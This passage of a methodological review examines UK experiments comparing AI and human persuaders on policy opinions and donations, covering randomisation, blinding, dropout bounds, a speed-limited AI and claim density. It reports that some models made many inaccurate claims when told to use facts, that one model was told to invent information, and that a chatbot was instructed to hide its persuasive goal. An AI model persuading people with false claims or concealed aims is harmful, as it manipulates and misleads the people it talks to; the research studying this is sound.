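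Debating and persuasion skills do overlap. In the same study, raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they judged the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. This fits the idea that good debating also persuades, although raters who were already drifting towards one side may have been more likely to call it the winner. Debaters also scored highest of the human groups in the UK trials, so their training seems to have helped in the new format.

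Canvassers, by contrast, are used to changing what strangers do, and they learn straight away whether they succeeded because the person either donates or doesn't. But they work mostly in person and for charities, and in Study 3 they had to type arguments about subjects such as the monarchy and peace terms for Ukraine. Hackenburg and colleagues chose canvassers partly because field experiments had shown that door-to-door conversations can produce lasting changes in political attitudes. The canvassers in Study 3 were fundraisers from a commercial firm who typed their messages, so they are not a close match for the people in those experiments.

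The trials also gave canvassers no chance to use their skill at starting conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that a political canvasser has to get someone's attention before they shut the door, whereas study participants volunteer theirs. Someone who has held 10,000 conversations has presumably become good at starting them, but in the trials the software always matched both the canvassers and the AI with paid, attentive partners.

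Study 4 removed some of the mismatch because the canvassers asked for money for a charity they knew. It's the paper's fairest test of professional experience, though the conversations were still in text and involved only 18 canvassers, all from one firm. More conversations by the same canvassers can make the estimate for this team more precise, but they can't show how another firm's staff would have done.

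### What "expert" means in these trials

Hackenburg and colleagues describe their opponents as "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". That is a fair description, but these people counted as experts on two different kinds of evidence. The selected laypeople had done well at the task itself, though in a noisy test. The debaters and canvassers had succeeded at something related, and nobody screened them for their ability to change someone's opinion in a text chat.

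*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) gives a rough scale of persuasive skill, from the median human, through the median professional "on-task" and the peak human, to superhuman persuasion. The professional level means salespeople making sales or diplomats negotiating, and Linch's examples of the peak include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions. Random laypeople belong at the bottom of this scale. Canvassers are close to professionals on-task when they raise money for Save the Children, apart from the medium, and less close when they argue about policy. The champion debaters are at or near the peak of competitive debating, but that doesn't put them at the peak of persuading strangers by text. It's hard to say who would be, because nobody competes at that professionally for a recorded score.

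The trials did not include salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Salespeople and negotiators might be better than debaters at finding out what the other person wants and working from there, but that matters more for a purchase or a deal than for an opinion on the state pension age. Politicians would bring knowledge of the issues and practice with hostile audiences, but much of their influence depends on who they are, which would have counted for little because persuadees didn't know whether their partner was human.

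The experiments also leave out people the persuadee already trusts. Recruiting more skilled strangers would not fix this, because a friend or relative knows what the persuadee cares about and has a record of being right or wrong. To test such people, researchers would have to recruit pairs who know each other and randomly assign each persuadee to talk with their own contact or with the AI. The persuadee would need to know when they were talking to their contact, so the researchers could no longer hide the partner's identity.

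## How were partner, side and length of conversation decided?

In the UK trials, software picked each persuadee's partner at random, the researchers fixed the side that every persuader argued, and the persuadee decided when to stop talking. Most of the rules make the comparison between AI and human persuaders fairer, but several also make the conversations less like those outside an experiment.

### Matching persuadees with live partners

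Human persuaders, unlike written messages, are not always available, which makes random assignment harder. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran sessions in four-hour windows when the human persuaders and the AI were online together, and their platform assigned each persuadee to a partner on arrival.

Running the AI and human conversations in the same time windows rules out differences in timing, because anyone who logs in can get either kind of partner. If the AI had talked to people overnight and the debaters only in the evening, the AI's persuadees would have included more shift workers, and a news story about pensions that broke in between could have changed one group's ratings but not the other's.

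The drawback is that the humans' time limits the size of the experiment. An AI can hold many conversations at once, while a debater needs about a quarter of an hour for each. Studies 1 and 2 together include 6,489 conversations with the unconstrained AI but only 1,030 with elite debaters before coaching. For groups of unequal size, the simple 95% confidence interval is roughly:

difference ± 1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

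If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 1,030 human conversations with 6,489 AI conversations gives a margin of error of about ±1.3 points. With 1,030 of each, the margin would be ±1.7, and with unlimited AI conversations it would still be ±1.2. Reducing it further would take more human conversations.

Some matches failed because no human was free. Only persuadees assigned to a human can be lost this way, so the human and AI groups could end up different. The loss does little harm if busy times are unrelated to who is arriving. It could cause bias if impatient people give up while waiting, because they may be easier or harder to persuade than patient people. Sending unmatched persuadees to the AI instead would also be risky, since the AI group would then contain extra people from the busiest times of day. Salvi and colleagues largely avoided the shortage by having participants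 serve as each other's opponents, but that only works when the human opponents need no special skill.

The software assigned persuadees at random, but no experiment could randomly assign nine years of debating experience. The trials can therefore show that talking with a debater rather than an AI caused people to change their views less, but not that debate training makes someone more persuasive, since debaters may also differ from laypeople in education, typing speed or confidence. Study 2's test of coaching has a similar weakness. It compares 43 debaters with their own earlier results, so any improvement could come from coaching, extra practice or the kind of debater who signs up a second time. Coaching a random half of the returning debaters would have separated these explanations.

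Randomisation also supports only comparisons between people who could have been assigned either partner. The AI's 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters comes from a model that pools all three studies of policy opinions, so it partly compares debaters with AI conversations that took place months later, with different persuadees and some different AI models. The AI in Study 1 alone led the debaters by 6.0 pp. The pooled figure covers a wider range of AI models, but random assignment better supports the 6.0 pp figure. Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusions did not change when they refitted the pooled model to allow for differences between studies.

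Many persuadees also took part more than once. The four studies include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, even though Study 4 allowed each person only one. Inviting people back makes an experiment cheaper, but someone on their third conversation knows what to expect and may have learned to recognise an AI. The statistical model adjusts for the number of earlier conversations, and the AI's lead also held among persuadees in their first session.

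### Arguing one side of each issue

Persuaders argued a fixed side on each of the ten issues. Every persuader who discussed the state pension age argued for raising it, and every persuader who discussed the monarchy argued for keeping it. A persuadee who already wanted a higher pension age still heard the case for it.

When the side is fixed, human persuaders have to prepare only one case per issue. The ratings are also simple to compare, since every group, including the control group, rates the same statement and a higher number always means more agreement.

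The fixed side also prevents an error that arises when the persuadee's first answer determines which side the persuader takes. Orchinik and Rand (2026) used the first answer this way in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told an AI to raise agreement among people who started below 40 and lower it among people who started above 60, and they chose the direction at random for people in between.

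Suppose someone's settled view is 55, but they are equally likely to place the slider at 45, 55 or 65. If they answer 65, the AI argues for a lower number. Their next rating will average 55, so on average they will seem to have moved ten points in the AI's direction even if the conversation had no effect on them. Answers of 45 or 55 don't offset this, because the AI's side is then chosen at random and the drift is as likely to count against the AI as for it.

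In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, people who had received no warning about AI persuasion moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side. Orchinik and Rand don't treat such before-and-after changes as clean estimates of persuasion, because they can include drift. They do treat the difference between people with and without a warning as clean, because the same drift affects both groups. In the UK trials, the side never depended on a person's first answer, so the comparison with the control group removes any drift.

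Salvi and colleagues assigned PRO and CON roles at random, which also breaks the link between the first answer and the side. People then argue both sides of every question, so the result doesn't depend on one side having the better arguments. Under this design, however, the UK debaters would have had to prepare 20 cases for their ten issues in eight hours.

Other experiments let the persuadee choose the subject. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did the same with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In politics, *Understanding the success and failure of online political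 debate* describes an experiment on whichever issue mattered most to each respondent.

This approach tests persuasion on beliefs that people hold. Both conspiracy studies required a starting confidence of at least about 50 out of 100, so every participant's confidence had plenty of room to fall. But the requirement screens out many people. Ballot and colleagues recruited 876 people and ended up with 554, and Boissin and colleagues kept 955 of the 1,997 who finished their study. Requiring a high starting score also brings back the problem of scores drifting down on their own, so a control group is important. In Ballot and colleagues' study, the control group discussed its experiences with the fire department, and its confidence in the conspiracy theories rose by 0.8 points, which suggests there was little downward drift in that sample.

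Letting persuadees choose the issue would have a more serious drawback in a contest between AI and human experts. A debater can't research a subject named a minute before the conversation, while a language model can draw on its training about almost anything. A fixed list of issues suits the UK researchers' aim of giving the humans the best possible chance.

Fixing the side creates a ceiling effect, because ratings stop at 100 and a persuadee who already agrees strongly can barely move. Suppose that, given enough room, the AI would raise anyone's rating by 14 points and a human would raise it by 8. A persuadee who starts at 40 ends at 54 with the AI and 48 with the human, a gap of 6. A persuadee who starts at 92 ends at 100 with either, so there is no gap. Persuadees who start near 100 therefore reduce both the measured effects and the measured gap between the AI and the human.

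Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was 8.7 pp for persuadees who agreed less at the start (a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions) and 3.7 pp for those who agreed more (three quarters of the way up). Part of the difference is probably a ceiling effect, because supporters had less room to increase their agreement. Supporters may also have heard most of the arguments already, which would leave the AI with fewer new things to tell them. Either way, a sample with more opponents of the ten stances would probably have shown a larger average lead.

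The trials also tested only one side of each issue, so their results may not hold for other arguments. No persuader made the case for a republic or for a lower pension age. The AI's lead might be smaller on a side with few facts to cite, or on one that a model tends to avoid defending because of how its developer trained it. The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty because the statistical model treats the ten issues as fixed. They describe how much the results might change with other people, but not with other issues.

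### Letting persuadees decide when to stop

Conversations could run to ten turns, and persuadees could leave after the second. Two turns are enough for a persuadee to raise an objection and get an answer. The median conversation took 14 minutes in the studies of policy opinions and 10 minutes in the study of donations.

Salvi and colleagues gave each conversation a fixed amount of time, while Boissin and colleagues set two rounds and Ballot and colleagues three. Equal time or equal rounds make it harder to argue that one persuader won by talking for longer. But a fixed format can cut people off mid-thought or make them continue when they have nothing more to say. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their debate stages differ from online conversations, which develop unpredictably.

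When persuadees can choose when to stop, the persuader also has to keep them interested. The persuasive effect then measures the total effect of being assigned a certain partner, including any effect the partner has on how long the conversation lasts. A dull persuader whose persuadees leave after two turns rightly gets a low score.

When persuadees can leave whenever they like, the length of the conversation is an outcome of the experiment, like the final rating. Comparing the persuaders only on long conversations therefore breaks the randomisation. In an invented example, half of the persuadees are receptive and half are stubborn, and software has split both types evenly between the human and the AI. Receptive people talk for a long time with either partner, but stubborn people leave the human after two turns and stay with the AI, so only the AI's long conversations include stubborn people.

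| Persuadees | Shift with a human | Shift with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive half | 10 points (long conversation) | 14 points (long conversation) |
| Stubborn half | 2 points (short conversation) | 4 points (long conversation) |
| Everyone | 6 points | 9 points |
| Long conversations only | 10 points | 9 points |

The AI moves both types of people further than the human does, and it leads by three points overall. Among long conversations, however, the human seems to lead by one point, because the human's long conversations include only receptive people and the AI's include everyone. The groups were alike when the software formed them, but sorting the conversations by length made them different.

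Researchers can safely compare the length of conversations between randomly assigned groups. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who learned that a chatbot was trying to persuade them changed their minds less than people who didn't. The researchers checked whether those people had left early, and found that they had written slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0). To find out whether longer conversations persuade more, researchers would have to set the number of turns at random. They would also have to do this to measure the effect of anything else that happens during a conversation, such as the number of facts a persuader mentions.

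### Hiding the partner's identity

The UK trials were single-blind. Persuadees did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, but the human persuaders knew their task. If persuadees had known, the results would have mixed the quality of the arguments with how people feel about taking advice from a machine.

Hiding the partner's identity doesn't stop people from guessing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, including those whose chatbot had no label. Almost 30% of those whose chatbot had no label remembered seeing one. Participants in the UK trials might have been less certain, because some were talking to humans, but the AI's replies may have revealed it, since they averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human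 debater, persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like.

Salvi and colleagues told participants that their goal was to persuade, not to work out whether their opponent was an AI. Most of those who faced GPT-4 still recognised that it was an AI. Whether this matters depends on how people react once they know, which researchers have tested by keeping the persuader the same and changing whether it is labelled as an AI.

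For written messages about policy, the label made no clear difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages on subjects such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the text, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (interval −2.9 to 0.8), and the increase was almost identical with the AI label and with no label. The researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so the result may not apply to bitterly contested ones. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

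*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found the same result in live conversations. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. The 90% interval for the difference was −2.0 to 2.1 points, well inside their margin of 3.7 points in either direction.

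Studies of conspiracy theories have had mixed results on whether it matters how a chatbot is introduced. Boissin and colleagues described the same chatbot either as an AI or as an "expert", and found no significant difference in how much people's confidence in their beliefs fell. Ballot and colleagues introduced theirs either as an AI or as a person, such as a trainee journalist, with delays and spelling mistakes. Compared with the control group, confidence fell by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI.

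Both results have weak points. In Boissin and colleagues' study, only 45% of the people who talked to the "expert" clearly described a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, so the label may have been too weak to show an effect. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but didn't apply a similar test to the AI-label group. If doubters are also harder to persuade, removing them makes the human label look more effective. The excluded people were similar to those who stayed in starting beliefs, age and education, but may not have been equally trusting. People may also care more about who is advising them when the subject is health.

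Other research found a benefit from the AI label. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own position. They were more open to the arguments when they believed an AI had made them, because they saw it as better informed and less intent on persuading. The experiments mainly measured openness to the other side rather than changes of opinion on the policy.

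In conversations about policy, the AI's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to persuadees recognising it. Any effect of the label in the most similar experiment was smaller than 3.7 points, and the AI led every human group in the UK trials by more than that. If Ballot and colleagues' result did apply to policy, persuadees who spotted the AI would have been harder to convince, so the AI would have led by more if they had all taken it for a human.

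Telling people about the persuader's purpose has a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the stance it would argue and an order to hide its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. Across their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning about AI models being "prompted" to persuade reduced opinion change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). If some of the change without a warning was the drift described earlier, which no warning can prevent, the warning removed an even larger share of the real persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that warnings about a chatbot's political bias also made it less persuasive.

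None of these warning experiments included human persuaders, so they can't show whether a warning would shrink the AI's lead over them. If a warning halved the AI's effect and left the elite debaters' effect unchanged, the debaters would be more persuasive than the AI. But people might be just as suspicious of a human who admits to being paid to change their mind. A trial that gave the same warning about both kinds of partner could test this, and it would also be closer to a campaign that has to disclose its aims.

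### Typing without shortcuts

The UK platform prevented humans from typing while they waited for their partner. It also disabled pasting, which made it harder for human persuaders to use text from another chatbot. Salvi and colleagues instead relied on a warning and read the debates afterwards to find offenders. Disabling pasting means nobody has to judge which conversations look suspicious, a judgement that could favour one group, but a persuader could still copy an answer by hand from a second screen.

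The ban also stopped honest persuaders from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared themselves. A debater who had spent hours researching the pension age had to retype every figure in every conversation. Campaign staff who text voters can start from a script, so the ban may have held back the human persuaders in these trials.

The block on typing while waiting kept the conversation in strict turns and stopped a persuader from writing a long reply to an argument that the persuadee hadn't finished making. It also slowed the humans down, because people in an ordinary chat often begin drafting while the other person is still writing. It didn't slow the AI, which can produce a whole reply in a moment once the message arrives. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds per reply in Study 1, and some of that delay may come from the rule rather than from how fast they think or type. The trials in which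 the researchers slowed the AI down test how much speed mattered.

### Persuadees who left before the end

Between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees left before giving their final rating, and in Studies 1 and 2 the rate differed between groups. If people annoyed by the argument quit when talking to a human but stay when talking to the AI, the persuadees who remain in the human group will be unusually receptive, and the trial will understate the AI's lead.

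The UK dropout rates are low for this kind of research. Boissin and colleagues lost 47.5% of the people assigned to the "expert" and 42.7% of those assigned to the AI. They checked their results by assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. That assumption is cautious for testing whether a conversation changes minds, but in a comparison of two persuaders it counts against whichever lost more people.

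Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results with Lee bounds, a method the economist David Lee proposed in 2009 for experiments where more people drop out of one group than another. It calculates the largest and smallest effects that are possible given the uneven dropout. Suppose software assigns ten persuadees to an AI and ten to a human. All ten finish with the AI, and their agreement rises by 0, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22 and 26 points, an average of 13. Only eight finish with the human, and their agreement rises by an average of 7 points.

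Because the software formed the groups at random, the AI group should also contain about two people who would have quit if they had been talking to the human. Nobody knows which two they are, so the method runs the comparison twice, once without the two people in the AI group who moved most and once without the two who moved least.

| People counted in the AI group | AI average | Human average | AI's lead |
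|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Without the two who moved most | 10.25 | 7 | 3.25 |
| Without the two who moved least | 15.75 | 7 | 8.75 |

The AI's true lead lies somewhere between 3.25 and 8.75 points, leaving aside ordinary chance. The answer applies only to people who would have finished with either partner, whom *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) calls "always-takers". In general, the share to remove from the group that kept more people is:

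trimmed share = (higher completion rate − lower completion rate) / higher completion rate

In the example this is (100% − 80%) / 100%, or 20%. Trimming a share that large can make the bounds too wide to be useful. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to trim 29.3% of its control group for one task. The estimated effect was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the effect could have been positive or negative.

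The UK trials lost far fewer people. Even if one group had lost 5.0% and the other 3.5%, the trimmed share would be (96.5% − 95.0%) / 96.5%, or about 1.6%. Removing 1.6% of a group can change its average by at most 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, and would usually change it by much less. The AI's smallest lead over any human group was 4.1 pp, against the coached debaters, so trimming 1.6% can't explain that lead.

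The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that switching partners can only push people's decisions to stay or leave in one direction. In the example, this means nobody who finished with the human would have quit on the AI. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds. It could easily fail here, because some people may quit when a human takes a minute and a half to reply, while others may quit when an AI sends them 300-word messages.

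A stricter check drops the assumption and fills in the missing ratings with the values least favorable to the AI. In the invented trial from the first section, the final averages were 64 for the AI and 58 for the human. Suppose the AI group lost 5.0% of its people, all of whom would have ended at 0, and the human group lost 3.5%, all of whom would have ended at 100. The averages become 60.8 and 59.5, and the AI's lead shrinks from 6 points to 1.3. In principle, losses of this size could therefore distort the lead this much, but only if everyone who left the AI had come to reject the stance completely and everyone who left the human had come to accept it completely.

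## Why did AI come out ahead?

The AI's main advantage in the UK trials was that it could give people far more information than a human persuader could type in the same time. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the message length and reply time of elite debaters, its lead over the best human group disappeared, which is good evidence that length and speed together mattered. The evidence that the AI's factual claims gave it the lead is less direct.

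### Coaching the debaters

In Study 2, the researchers first tried to close the gap by coaching the 43 elite debaters who returned. A tool showed the debaters the AI's instructions and their own past results. It also let them chat with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in an old conversation. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters argued the same ten issues again under the same incentives.

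The debaters started to write more like the AI. Compared with their own Study 1 messages, they wrote about 10 more words per message (+19%) and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (+54%). But a 54% rise implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, while the AI made about 37.

The change increased the debaters' persuasive effect by only 1.0 pp (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Their total effect of 9.7 pp was the largest of any human group, but the AI's effect was still 4.1 pp larger (interval 2.5 to 5.7).

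The AI had led the debaters by 6.0 pp in Study 1, so its lead shrank by 1.9 pp. About half of that came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest, about 0.9 pp, came from a slightly weaker result for the AI in Study 2, which used different persuadees.

Coaching also didn't make the debaters faster. They averaged 54 words every 95 seconds in Study 1 and 59 words every 110 seconds in Study 2, or a little over 30 words a minute in both, including the time they spent reading and thinking. At that pace, a debater would need almost nine minutes to write one reply as long as the AI's average of 294 words. Even a debater who had learned to argue exactly like the AI couldn't have delivered as much material in the same time.

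### Slowing the AI down

The researchers also tried to close the gap by limiting the AI. Their constrained AI waited about as long as a debater before replying and wrote about as much. Each wait was drawn at random from a bell curve centred near 92 seconds, with the extremes cut off.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Turns per conversation | Claims per conversation | Gap to the unconstrained AI |
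|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | −4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | (reference) |

The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6), so either could still be slightly better. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 pp (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Software assigned persuadees to the two versions at random, so the constraints must have caused that 4.2 pp difference.

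Conversations with the unconstrained and constrained AI both ran to about six and a half turns, so the unconstrained AI didn't win by keeping people talking longer. The constrained AI's tie with the coached debaters is harder to interpret, because the debaters' conversations had fewer turns. Multiplying words per reply by turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unconstrained AI, 350 for the constrained AI and 280 for the debaters. The constrained AI's replies were about as long as the debaters', but it wrote about a quarter more per conversation.

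The constrained AI tied with the strongest human group, the coached debaters. If the two were equally persuasive, the AI moved opinion by about 9.7 pp, compared with 4.7 pp for random laypeople and 7.2 pp for selected laypeople in Study 1. The comparison is rough because the laypeople took part in a different study, but it suggests that an AI limited to human speed would still beat ordinary people and would lose its lead only over trained ones.

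Getting a language model to write messages of a set length is harder than it sounds. Models followed the instruction loosely, and some regularly overshot while others undershot. The researchers therefore corrected each model's average during the study by giving it a new target every day. Let *E* be the average length they wanted by the end, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the sample already collected. The final average combines the messages already written with those still to come:

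*p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × target = *E*

Solving for the target gives:

target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

The researchers set *E* at 51 words. Suppose half the sample has been collected and the model has averaged 60 words. The next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. If the model then averages 42 words for the second half, the overall average will be 51. If it overshoots again, the next day's target falls further.

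The correction works best early on. If the model averaged 60 words per message over the first 80% of the sample, the target for the rest would have to drop to (51 − 0.8 × 60) / 0.2, or 15 words, to bring the overall average to 51. The constrained AI averaged 55 words per message, slightly above the 51-word target but almost the same as the debaters' 54 in Study 1.

This method matches average message length across the whole study, not within each conversation. In the example, persuadees in the first half read 60-word messages and those in the second half read 42-word ones. That shouldn't affect the comparison much unless small differences in length have large effects on persuasion.

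### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the AI's higher throughput helped because producing more text in a given time left room for more factual claims. They measured this as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes per conversation. An automated tool extracted each claim from the persuaders' messages and checked it by searching the web.

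If facts explain the AI's advantage, constraining the AI should mainly make its conversations seem less informative. After the conversation, persuadees rated their partner on several 0–100 scales. With the constrained AI, ratings fell by about 11.8 points each for argument strength and how much the persuadee had learned, by 6.8 points for feeling understood, and by 6.4 for enjoyment.

This pattern fits the claim-density account but isn't strong evidence for it. The ratings of warmth and enjoyment also fell, by more than half as much. Persuadees gave all these ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds less may have rated the arguments as weaker for that reason.

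Claim density should also predict which persuaders do best. The researchers divided the first two studies into 13 conditions, such as a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI, and plotted each condition's persuasive effect against its average number of claims. A straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.89, meaning that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions.

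They plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. Along a straight line on that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 10 to 20. Each extra claim therefore adds less than the one before, which may be why the unconstrained AI wasn't eight times as persuasive as the coached debaters, though it made about eight times as many claims.

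An R² this high is weak evidence about individual persuadees, because every point is an average. Each condition's claim count comes from between 179 and 1,717 conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. Claims could explain almost all of the gaps between conditions but very little about why one persuadee moved by 30 points and another by none.

The line may simply connect a cluster of humans, who make few claims, to a cluster of AIs, which make many. To check this, the researchers fitted the two separately and found an R² of 0.89 among humans and 0.90 among versions of the AI. But the studies had only four human groups, and four points with no real relationship would fit a line that well about 6% of the time. The groups that made more claims may also have been better persuaders for other reasons, such as training, preparation or pay.

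The researchers also used individual conversations to predict each persuadee's final rating from the number of claims and whether the partner was an AI or a human. If AI had some other advantage, it should still have been ahead of humans who made the same number of claims. The remaining difference was 0.9 points when the constrained AI was excluded (P = 0.38) and 1.4 points in the opposite direction when it was included (P = 0.07). When the researchers put the numbers of claims and words into the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

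Those results have the same weakness as comparisons between long and short conversations. Researchers did not randomize the number of claims people heard, so receptive people may have stayed longer and heard more of them.

The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters doesn't fit the account well either. The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters about 4.6. On the logarithmic scale, 12 is nearly halfway between 4.6 and the unconstrained AI's 37. If only the number of claims mattered, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 1.9 pp, nearly half of the unconstrained AI's 4.1 pp lead. It had no lead over them, and the upper end of the interval is 1.6 pp.

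The debaters may therefore have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by using their few facts at the right moment. The mismatch suggests that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation, though it is small and the debaters' claim count is rough.

Other results fit the account better. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more, as expected if the AI persuades by telling people things they don't know. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp.

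Even if the number of claims matters, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons. Each claim might persuade people a little more. More claims might raise the chance that someone hears the one argument that works on them. Or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

These explanations have different practical consequences. If one good argument accounts for most of the persuasion, a human who found it early could match the AI with far less text. If people are instead impressed by the length of the list of arguments, its contents hardly matter.

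### Facts across 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, an earlier and much larger study, is the source of the idea that facts drive AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and counted 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Only AIs did the persuading, so the study can't explain why AI outperformed humans. But the researchers varied the AI's instructions at random, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing debaters with laypeople.

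The AI received one of eight prompts. A basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy, such as telling stories or providing facts and evidence. The facts and evidence prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 pp. Two prompts did worse than the basic one. One told the AI to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other told it to use deep canvassing, a method built on listening and sharing personal experiences.

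The prompts that produced more claims were usually more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but the interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Across all the conditions in the study, claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. Among models their developers had already trained for general use, it explained 75%.

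The prompt experiment shows that telling an AI to use facts makes it more persuasive. The number of facts may not be the reason, because such a prompt also changes the tone, structure and kind of argument. Results on opinions may not apply to actions, since other work by the same team found fact-heavy conversations less effective at getting people to act politically.

*Levers* also shows that the number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive an AI is. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a persuadee's mind the most. At each turn, the AI then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 pp and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 pp, so most of the gain must have come from something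 else, such as better claims or better wording.

Claim counts are also hard to compare between studies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same information prompt as the *Levers* study and 60 of the same issues. Its AI made about 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the 0.7 in *Levers*, probably because the model was newer. Its median conversation contained 7 claims, and support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label. In the UK trials, the constrained AI made 12 claims and moved people by less than 10 points. The issues, participants and counting tools differed, so only comparisons within one study give much evidence of how persuasive each claim is.

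### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

In the UK trials, false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims, the fit between the number of claims and opinion change across the 13 conditions dropped from an R² of 0.89 to 0.75. If only true claims persuaded people, including the false ones should have made the fit worse. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally strongly associated with opinion change.

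Persuadees barely noticed the inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the persuadee's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This isn't surprising, since few people could check a figure about pension spending in the middle of a chat.

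Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Reporting only an average for "AI" hides this difference.

Telling an AI to use more facts can also make it less accurate. The *Levers* study found this in the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
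| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The information prompt also led the same version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. A model that has to produce that many facts may run out of ones it can recall reliably and start guessing.

The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation, nearly seven of them (30%) inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them (16%) inaccurate, in the average condition.

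Those results don't show whether the false claims helped to persuade people or were just a side effect of making so many claims. The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. This didn't make it more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 pp lower, P = 0.16). The number of false claims also wasn't linked to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that the false claims were a side effect.

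The instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A change that small was unlikely to affect persuasion visibly, so the test was weak. The evidence is consistent with false claims persuading about as well as true ones, but does not suggest that they persuade better. Tuning an AI only to persuade would therefore not discourage false claims.

### Length, speed and facts

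Study 2 changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together, testing only two of the four possible combinations, so it can't show how much each contributed.

| | Reply in under a second | Reply in about 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| About 294 words | Unconstrained AI | Not tested |
| About 55 words | Not tested | Constrained AI |

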